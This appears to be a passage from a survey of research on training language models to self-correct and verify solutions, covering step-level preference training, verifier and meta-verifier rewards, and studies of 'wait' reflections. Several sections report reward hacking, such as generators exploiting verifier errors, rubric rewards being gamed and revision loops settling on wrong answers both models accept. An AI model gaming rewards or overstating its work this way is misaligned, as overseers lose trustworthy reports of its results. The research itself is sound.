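*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) keeps the wrong step in the trace and trains the model to respond to it. A solution can contain ordinary steps, error-detection steps such as "The previous step is incorrect", and fixed steps that replace the faulty one. Its method, SFS-DPO, uses preference training, which makes a model more likely to write one text and less likely to write another.

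The first stage uses an existing method called Step-DPO, in which the model sees the correct beginning of a solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, the beginning already ends in a wrong step, and the model learns to prefer pointing out the error and correcting it to continuing from it. The researchers made 8,416 examples for the second stage by joining a stock phrase to the correct step from the first stage's data. In a variant, GPT-4o also supplied an explanation of the error.

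In one problem, a custodian works 8 hours a day and cleans 80 classrooms over 5 days, spending 15 minutes on each. The task is to find the percentage of the working day spent cleaning. Before this training, a Qwen2 model divided the total cleaning time by the length of one day and got 250%. It noted that this was impossible but repeated the same calculation. After training, the model also got 250% and recognized the contradiction, but at first misidentified the faulty step. It then divided the 20 hours of cleaning by the 40 hours worked over the 5 days and got the correct answer, 50%.

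The paper tests seven models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Comparing the full method with Step-DPO shows how much the correction stage added. The table gives the average gain over the untrained models, in percentage points.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| With correction stage | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| With correction stage and explanations | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Most of the improvement on MATH thus came from learning to write better steps, as did most of the largest gain on unfamiliar problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 57.4% to 68.3% on Chinese university entrance problems, but Step-DPO alone brought it to 67.0%. Correction training without the first stage lowered the MATH scores of two Qwen2 models, one from 53.9% to 53.1% and the other from 55.7% to 53.1%.

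Flagging more errors did not make models more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two earlier methods flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps but scored below 49% on MATH, while SFS-DPO flagged 33% and scored 51.0%. According to the paper, this is because the earlier methods taught the model to correct itself too readily. In one example, a model trained with an earlier method found the right answer, 330, but kept rechecking and changed it to 165.

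The paper also reports a "self-correction rate", which is hard to interpret because the paper uses the term in two ways. It defines the rate as the share of solutions containing a self-correction that are right, but discusses it as how often the model corrects itself. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 37.0% to 28.8% as accuracy rose. Under either meaning, that model's gain more likely came from better steps than from better correction.

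## Training models to verify whole solutions

Developers can also train a model to review finished solutions in verifier passes. These passes usually form part of a loop:

1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier reviews the solution and accepts or rejects it.
3. After a rejection, the generator uses the criticism to write a new version, which goes back to the verifier.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the allowed rounds run out. The generator and verifier can be separate models or one model with two prompts. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, that solution becomes final. A rejection helps the generator only if the criticism identifies a real fault.

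### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

When a problem has a known answer, training a verifier to give the right verdict is simple. A program compares the solution's answer with the known one and rewards the verifier if its verdict matches the result. But the known answer does not show which step is faulty, so a verifier can earn the full reward with worthless criticism.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) give an example in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. The problem is to count the triples of whole numbers a, b and c from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The correct count is 48, but the solution gave 54. An untrained verifier, Qwen3-8B, rejected the solution, but then calculated the correct count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the answer was "actually correct". A reward based only on the verdict would give this review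 full credit, because the verifier did reject a wrong solution.

Such cases are common even among strong models. *AdvancedMathBench* compares models' reviews of 888 proofs with experts' analyses of the same proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. Across the eleven models tested, the average gap between these two rates was 12.3 percentage points.

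### Rewarding accurate criticism

Many problems in advanced mathematics ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. For these, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on expert judgements. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample on three levels:

- **1:** complete and rigorous.
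- **0.5:** sound overall, with minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** a fatal error or a serious gap.

The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then score the proof. If its review followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the verifier's. For a proof that the experts had scored 0, the verifier therefore received a reward of 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0 for a score of 1.

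This reward has the same weakness as a reward based on known answers. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if it has invented every fault on its list. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that reviews the review. Experts rated a set of reviews, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict the ratings. A review earns 1 if all the faults it reports are real and its score fits them, 0.5 if only some are real, and 0 if none are. The verifier's reward became

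(format) × (score accuracy) × (meta-verifier's rating),

so a review that contained only invented faults earned nothing.

With this reward, the average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so an independent judge might have found a smaller gain. The result suggests that the verifier invented fewer faults, but not that it became better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

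The meta-verifier does not check for missed faults. Under its instructions, a review that reports no errors passes even if the proof contains obvious ones. The verifier is penalized for missing a fault only if that leads to the wrong score. If a proof has three fatal errors, a review that finds one of them can still earn full marks.

There is some direct evidence that rewarding reasons helps. *AdvancedMathBench* trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and reasons, using the experts' analyses to judge the reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, compared with 51.6% before training. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs, down from 76.1%. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two verifiers may be partly due to chance. For tasks involving images, the verifier in *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) marks the location of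 an error in a form that a program can check, which avoids having to judge explanations in words. Separate rewards for verdict and location worked better than a joint one.

### Rewarding an honest report

A good verifier can improve a generator, but Shao and colleagues wanted the generator to recognise its own mistakes. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by a self-analysis in the verifier's format. Its reward is

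0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (rating of the self-analysis),

or zero if the format is wrong. The verifier supplies both the proof's score and the rating of the self-analysis.

Suppose the generator writes a proof with a fatal error, and the verifier scores the proof 0. If the generator honestly scores its proof 0 and describes the error, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it dishonestly scores the proof 1 and mentions no error, its score is as far as possible from the verifier's, so it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × 1 = 0.

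| Proof | Self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal error (0) | Scores it 0 and describes the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error (0) | Scores it 0 but invents the faults | 0 |
| Fatal error (0) | Scores it 1 | 0 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Scores it 0.5 and describes them | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Scores it 1 | 0.50 |
| Sound (1) | Scores it 1 | 1 |
| Sound (1) | Scores it 0 and invents faults | 0.76 |

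Honest self-assessment always increases the generator's reward, but a better proof increases it much more. A generator that finds a fatal error can receive 0.24 for reporting it, or 1 for repairing it and then correctly approving the result. This encourages the generator to look for errors before it finishes.

However, the reward does not encourage the generator to report uncertainty. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of containing a fatal error. A self-score of 1 adds 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average, a self-score of 0 adds at most 0.096, and a self-score of 0.5 adds at most 0.12. The generator therefore does best by giving the proof a 1, even though that score will be wrong 40% of the time. It also receives the full reward for approving a flawed proof if the verifier misses the flaw too.

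Shao and colleagues did not publish a comparison with a generator trained without the self-analysis term. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, dropped the term from a later system by setting its weight to 0 and the other weight to 1. Even so, training the model to write proofs made it a stricter verifier. When all eight of its reviews had to approve a proof, the original model accepted 31.6% of flawed proofs and rejected 22.8% of correct ones. After training, these rates were 12.4% and 64.2%. Three other language models labelled the proofs as correct or flawed, so the rates depend on those labels.

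### Searching with thousands of reviews

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a large search in which their final generator wrote and reviewed all the proofs:

1. It writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight reviews, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes a new proof for each pair, so a round produces up to 512 new proofs, which join the pool.
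4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

Requiring 64 approvals catches flaws that the model notices only some of the time, but not flaws that every review misses. The search can also cost up to about $3,000 per problem, as Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*.

Mathematical experts graded the proofs this search produced for three competitions. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, the model solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually found real faults in its own proofs. Experts working with the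 researchers also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

The system's own verifier graded the other tests. In one test, of 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects. In another, of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the model revised each proof up to seven times using its own criticism, and the average score rose with the number of revisions. For each problem, the proof the model itself scored highest was also better than average.

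These grades are weaker evidence than the experts' grades because the generator was trained to score well with this verifier. They may overstate the generator's lead over the other models even if graders do not generally favour models of the same family. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found almost no such preference after accounting for the quality of the proofs.

Models' grades can differ from human ones, as official grading at the 2026 IMO showed. Moshkov and colleagues' system received 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of three models had each put the total at about 32. The whole difference came from two problems that the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot shared by the models.

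### A teacher that has seen the solution

Expert reviews of proofs are expensive. Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification, instead uses reference solutions, which already exist for many problems. A model that cannot find a flaw on its own can often find it by comparing the faulty solution with a correct one. In this method, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student receives only the problem and the attempt, as it will when the trained model is used.

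The student writes a review. At each token, the teacher reads the same text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also earns a reward for the right verdict. Training the student to imitate the teacher's finished reviews did not help. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the student never practising how to continue from its own text. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models to imitate corrections.

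The main tests used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. The researchers chose problems that it usually failed. It had solved the "hard" problems in fewer than 20% of its attempts and had never solved the "hardest" ones. The table gives the results on science questions after repeated review.

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without review | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with an untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
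| Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The rise from 1.5% to 21.0% is large, but the choice of questions favours review. Nearly all the first answers in the hardest group are wrong, so a verifier that rejects too many answers does little damage. The break-even rule implies that the same verifier could be much less useful to a generator that is usually right. Many of the questions are also multiple-choice, and rejecting the wrong option the model picks most often may be enough to make it try another.

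The gains were smaller in mathematics. The trained verifier raised final accuracy on the hard problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. On the hardest problems, accuracy reached 5.5%, about twice the result with an untrained verifier. A trained verifier with half as many weights did almost as well on the hard problems, at 26.4%.

Wu and Raghunathan tested whether the criticism itself had improved by replacing the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varying only the comments. On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's comments already raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with saying only that a solution was wrong. The trained verifier's comments raised it by a further 3.2 points.

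Some of the trained verifier's comments are good. In one problem, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The solution assumed that the limit was close to the average of the starting numbers and answered 1,010. The untrained verifier accepted this, but the trained one objected that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The correct answer is 1,347.

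Other comments contradict themselves. The trained verifier correctly rejected an answer to a problem about a slow watch, but it objected to an elapsed time of 140 hours and then calculated the correct time as 140 hours. Its criticism therefore didn't identify an error that a generator could fix.

### Scores that rise while accuracy stands still

Wu and Raghunathan found that with an untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy hardly changed. A loop that stops at the first acceptance can produce this pattern even if the solutions don't improve. Suppose a verifier accepts a random 30% of the wrong solutions it checks each round, and revision never fixes any of them. Out of 100 wrong solutions, the loop accepts 30 in the first round, 51 by the end of the second and 83 by the end of the fifth, although all of them are still wrong.

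The generator can make this worse by changing whatever the verifier criticised without fixing the underlying error. Revision then settles on a wrong solution that both generator and verifier accept as essentially correct, which Dang and colleagues call a "cognitive well". They observed it in prompted proof pipelines. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* had already described the same pattern for essays in 2024. In that experiment, the same model wrote and scored the essays, and its scores diverged from those of human readers who used the same criteria.

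Self-trained verification reduced the problem. When the trained and untrained verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct as those accepted by the untrained one. The trained verifier's acceptances also became more reliable as the loop continued, while the untrained verifier's did not.

A generator trained against a verifier can also learn which errors the verifier accepts, so its scores rise without its answers becoming more accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this in small controlled runs. Before training, the model already exploited the verifier's errors in 56.2% of its answers. During training, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

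A more accurate verifier helps but may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers for medical and scientific answers. When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, the scores it assigned rose sharply, but scores from an independent panel of models soon levelled off. On a separate medical test, the generator lost a quarter of its gain as training continued. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as verifier, performance on that test kept improving, but the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded answers.

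### A weak result for the meta-verifier

Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding the verifier through a meta-verifier and found little effect. This is weak evidence against DeepSeekMath-V2's method. They did not have Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2, a strong model that had not been trained on the experts' ratings of reviews. Their verifier was also small, and it checked problems with short answers instead of proofs.

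The original meta-verifier, from DeepSeekMath-V2, might not have done much better in this test. It checks reviews for invented faults and passes any review that reports none, but a central problem in these loops was that the verifier accepted wrong solutions. A teacher with a reference solution can show the student a fault it has missed. The two methods address different errors, so a system might benefit from both.

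### Whether practice at verifying improves solving

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training a model only to judge its own answers also makes it better at solving problems. At each training step, the model answered a set of mathematics problems, and a program marked the answers right or wrong by comparing them with the known answers. The model then judged whether its answers were right, and it earned a reward only for correct judgements. Half of the answers it judged were right and half were wrong, so always giving the same verdict would earn the reward only half the time.

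The table compares training models to verify solutions with ordinary training on solving problems, and with a method that alternates between the two. It gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and, where available, the average number of tokens per solution.

| Model | Practice at solving | Practice at verifying | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
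| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

Models that practiced verifying thus did about as well as models that practiced solving, and they wrote much shorter solutions. But in a separate test of the smallest model, neither kind of training helped much. A majority vote among its answers to 500 competition problems was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after practice at solving and 55.2% after practice at verifying.

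A likely reason for the transfer is that judging an answer often requires solving the problem, which gives the model much the same practice as finding its own answer. Chen and colleagues propose instead that the model learns to notice errors as it reasons. Their evidence is that the model trained to verify recovered more often than the one trained to solve after GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems. Both explanations may be partly right, though planted errors may be easier to notice than the model's own.

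Transfer from solving to verifying is less consistent. Practice at solving raised the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while practice at verifying raised it to 62.3%. For the largest model, however, practice at solving raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as practice at verifying, which raised it to 69.5%. The claim that solving does not teach verifying may therefore apply mainly to very small models. Chen and colleagues did not test any model with more than 7 billion weights.

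The form of the verification task may also matter. *$V_1$* (2026) reports better results from training a model to compare two of its own solutions than from training it to judge one at a time.

### How much of the review is the model's own

None of these verifiers needs an expert or a known answer once training is over. All of them depend on outside information during training.

| Method | Human judgement | Known answers or solutions |
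|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for proofs and for reviews | None |
| *AdvancedMathBench* verifier | Experts' analyses of about 2,000 proofs | None in the reward, apart from the experts' analyses |
| Self-trained verification | None | Reference solutions for the teacher, final answers for the verdict |
| Learning to self-verify | None | Final answers |

When DeepSeekMath-V2 searches for a proof, it is doing intrinsic self-correction, because the same model writes, reviews and revises every proof. Chen and colleagues' models also do this when they judge their own answers. Self-trained verification is a borderline case because the verifier starts as a copy of the generator but is then trained separately. All these models learned to recognise faults partly from people or answer keys, so their success does not show that a model could learn this from its own judgement alone.

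Shao and colleagues went some way towards removing people from training. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and the verifier needed new examples. The researchers automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier reviews each new proof many times.
2. Whenever a review reports a fault, the system runs several meta-verifications and treats the review as valid if most of them confirm it.
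3. If enough valid reviews give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label. If no review finds a real fault, the label is 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced the experts' labels entirely, and quality checks found that they agreed well with expert judgement. But if every review misses a proof's flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

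A teacher with a reference solution avoids that problem but may have others. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) cites research in which similar teachers failed to distinguish right from wrong solutions and this kind of training made reasoning models backtrack less. The models in that research learned to solve problems rather than review solutions, so a verifier may not have the same faults.

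Wu and Raghunathan also tested how much a generator could learn without reference solutions. They took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, rewarding it when its final answer was right.

| Generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the loop | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Trained with its own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
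| Trained with the trained verifier's criticism | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain did not require reference solutions, and much of it appeared in the first attempt, before any review. However, even the generator that trained with its own criticism learned from a reward based on known final answers.

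## Observation of unprompted self-checking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. In the middle of a solution, the model writes "wait", returns to an earlier step, and confirms or changes it. Researchers have counted these checks in thousands of ordinary traces to see how often the checks correct anything. The counts cover mistakes that models make on their own, unlike experiments with planted errors, but researchers have to judge what each check achieved from the text alone.

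### How "wait" entered the traces

Interest in this behaviour grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The training rewarded correct final answers in the required format and included no examples of how to reason. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its reasoning traces grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often.

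DeepSeek called this change an "aha moment", after a trace in which an intermediate version of the model worked on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Partway through the algebra, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The published excerpt omits parts of the trace and doesn't show a correction. The last equation before the interruption is right, and afterwards the model squares both sides, as it had the first time.

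DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already did some self-checking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model wrote "aha" and "wait" in its answers to 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, found such phrases about twice as often in one model trained by reinforcement learning as in Qwen2.5-VL, which had no such training. Answers containing them were right 18.7% of the time in the trained model and 20.2% in Qwen2.5-VL. The phrases may appear mostly on hard questions, so these figures don't show that reflection lowers accuracy.

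Other training runs showed no sudden change. In *Logic-RL* (2025), some reflection was present by the tenth training step, and words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common over 1,800 steps. *SRPO* (2025) describes little checking at first, then a gradual rise. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication that found reflection at the very start of training.

A likely reason for these differences is that the models saw different data before reinforcement learning. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted a model as using the word if it wrote "wait" at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

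| Training | Models that use "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Imitation of reasoning traces, base model lacks the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the first row, accuracy on competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, almost always without the word. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released every stage of training, the rate was 0.04 after pretraining and rose to 4.03 after a further stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised it from about 5 to about 13.

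Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait" from a model's reasoning. Kou and colleagues first trained a small model on 512 traces full of sentences beginning with "Wait", and it then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The result was nearly the same when the model had room for longer answers, so pressure to be brief does not explain it. Counting "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model has learned to check itself, since a model can check its work in other words or become more accurate without visible checking.

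### What happens after the first answer

A better measure is whether the answer changes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to mark every line that gave a candidate answer, either directly or as a value one trivial step away from it. If the problem asks for the last three digits of N, for example, the line N = 123456 gives the candidate 456. A program then compared the candidates with the correct answer.

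The researchers called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they repeated the previous answer or followed one right answer with another. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The table gives average accuracy for the first candidate and for the final answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

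| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Tokens after first candidate | Net gain as a share of wrong first candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 25% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 20% | 11% |
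| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 17% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% | 8% |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points, for which the models used 16.8–47.8% of their tokens. The averages in the table imply a somewhat lower share, 15–41%.

The figure of 2% makes reflection look less useful than it is. Most first candidates are right, so most reflections have nothing to correct, and one trace can contain several reflections on the same answer. Qwen3-8B's gain of 3.5 points is equivalent to correcting 19% of its wrong first candidates. The share it repaired must be at least that high, because the gain is net of any right answers that reflection made wrong. That is still low for a process that uses more than a quarter of the tokens, but it is much higher than 2%.

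Reflection was also poorly matched to difficulty. Qwen3-8B wrote about seven candidates per trace on MATH-500, the easiest set, and about four on the harder 2024 AIME problems. Its reflections raised accuracy by 5.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 points on the AIME.

Candidate extraction seems fairly reliable. People checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and judged 94% of the extractions correct. But they checked only the candidates that the language model had marked, so the number it missed is unknown. If it missed a wrong first answer that the reasoning model later corrected, the trace would count as right from the start.

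### Why training on reflections still helps

Training on traces full of reflections improves a model, which is puzzling if reflections rarely correct anything. Kang and colleagues tested this effect with traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and having the model that wrote each trace finish from there. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these sets. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest only 3,405.

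Training on the longest traces gave higher accuracy than training on the shortest. The table shows how much of this advantage, averaged over the two trained models, came from each of its two sources.

| Source of the traces | Total advantage | From better first candidates | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 points | 2.65 points | 1.15 points |

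Almost all the benefit came from better first candidates with Qwen3-8B's traces, but later reflection supplied about 30% of it with DeepSeek-R1's, so the result depends on which model's traces are imitated. The researchers suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it choose a good one at the start. They did not test this explanation separately.

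Because the selected traces repeat the right answer many times, they contain few corrections to learn from. A second experiment varied the share of problems whose trace contained a real correction from none to all, with almost no effect. The chance that Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, and its accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3%. Training models specifically to correct themselves by imitation had similar trouble raising the repair rate.

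Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy mainly by making the first candidate answer correct more often. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-candidate accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by only 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### Corrections before the first answer

These counts begin only when the trace contains an answer. Suppose a model solving the pen problem writes "3 × 4 = 14. Wait, that's 12. So her change is 20 − 12 = 8." The first candidate answer is 8, so the trace counts as right on the first try, even though the model corrected an error before reaching it. On average, Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 tokens before its first candidate and 3,300 after it. This method doesn't count any corrections in the longer part, so a "better first try" may include better self-correction before the first candidate.

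Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 classify each step in reasoning traces from four models on mathematics problems. Often, a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 then divided these reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

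The other 5–15% of rechecks found an error. If a third of all steps are reflective, the rechecks that found an error make up roughly 1–3% of all steps, or two to six in a trace of 200. Corrections may therefore be a regular part of solving a problem even though most checks find no error, which is the correct result when the step was right.

The exact share of rechecks that are necessary is uncertain. Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from another set of problems and again used GPT-5 to label them. About 30% counted as necessary because they had found or corrected an error, at least twice the share in the first analysis.

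### How much rechecking a model can skip

Removing checks shows more directly what they contribute. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This cut token use by 29.9% but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the number of wrong answers rose by about a quarter. With a second small model that read the problem and decided whether to allow up to three candidates, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%.

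Long and colleagues instead interrupted individual rechecks. When a model began one, their program could insert a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. One version always inserted the sentence. The selective version found the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Neither version interrupted rethinks. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems, with the reduction in length in brackets.

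| Model | All checks allowed | All detected rechecks interrupted | Selective interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (11.4%) | 81.4% (8.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (11.0%) | 65.8% (7.8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (12.7%) | 83.5% (8.9%) |

The models could therefore skip some of their rechecks, which shortened the text by about 8–9% and changed accuracy by less than one point. The small gains are weak evidence that skipping checks improves answers, because two of the five sets have only 30 problems each. Interrupting every recheck on MATH-500 produced the largest reduction in text in the study, 20.3%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective version shortened the text by at most 16.8%.

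The wording of the interruption mattered. After "No need to check", one model wrote "Wait, but let me check" and started checking again, sometimes several times. Adding an instruction to proceed to the next step worked better.

A simpler method uses the probability that the model assigns to "wait". *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the opening words of reflections that merely affirm earlier text tend to have lower probabilities than those of other reflections. The researchers therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low, which shortened the output of five models by 8.4–18.7% at nearly the same accuracy. Because the probabilities of the two kinds of reflection overlap, the method also blocks some useful checks, but a model can still begin a check with another word.

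### What sets off a needless check

A model may recheck a correct result because it conflicts with the model's initial guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured these guesses by making reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then let the models reason normally. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers to an AIME problem were around 20. When it reasoned, it reached the correct answer, 211, early on but kept checking at length.

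The researchers split counting, logic and AIME problems into halves by how far the immediate answers were from the reasoned one. Reasoning traces were 21–43% longer in the half with the larger gap. The first complete attempt was about equally long in both halves, so the extra length came mostly from later checking. On the AIME problems, the immediate answers were right at most 3.3% of the time, so disagreement with them is almost no evidence that the reasoning is wrong.

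To test the cause, Dang, Li and colleagues deleted the question from the context as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model had reached an answer. The model could still read its own reasoning, but nothing could prompt the hunch again. The reasoning that followed was 31–53% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem. The model checked more after being trained to have wrong hunches and less after being trained to have accurate ones.

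Deleting the question also prevents a reviewer from catching some errors, such as the wrong plan in the pen problem. The stable accuracy suggests that the model rarely caught such errors in these tests even when it could see the question, or that it offset the ones it missed by keeping right answers it would otherwise have abandoned.

### Contradictions that a trace never acknowledges

Counts of checks leave out the errors that a model passes over. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, count both. Their benchmark tests abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some evidence, in 27 sets of problems such as diagnoses, mysteries and system failures. The language model gpt-oss-120b divides each trace into steps and applies two definitions:

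- **Backtracking step:** the model explicitly recognises an error or contradiction in its earlier reasoning and changes direction.
- **Unresolved contradiction:** a later step contradicts a claim, and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict.

On average across eight models, unresolved contradictions were more common in traces that ended in wrong answers. This difference was present from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. Backtracking was also more common in wrong traces, especially around the middle. It was therefore not a sign of success in these tests, but this doesn't mean that it causes errors, since a model has more reason to backtrack on a hard problem.

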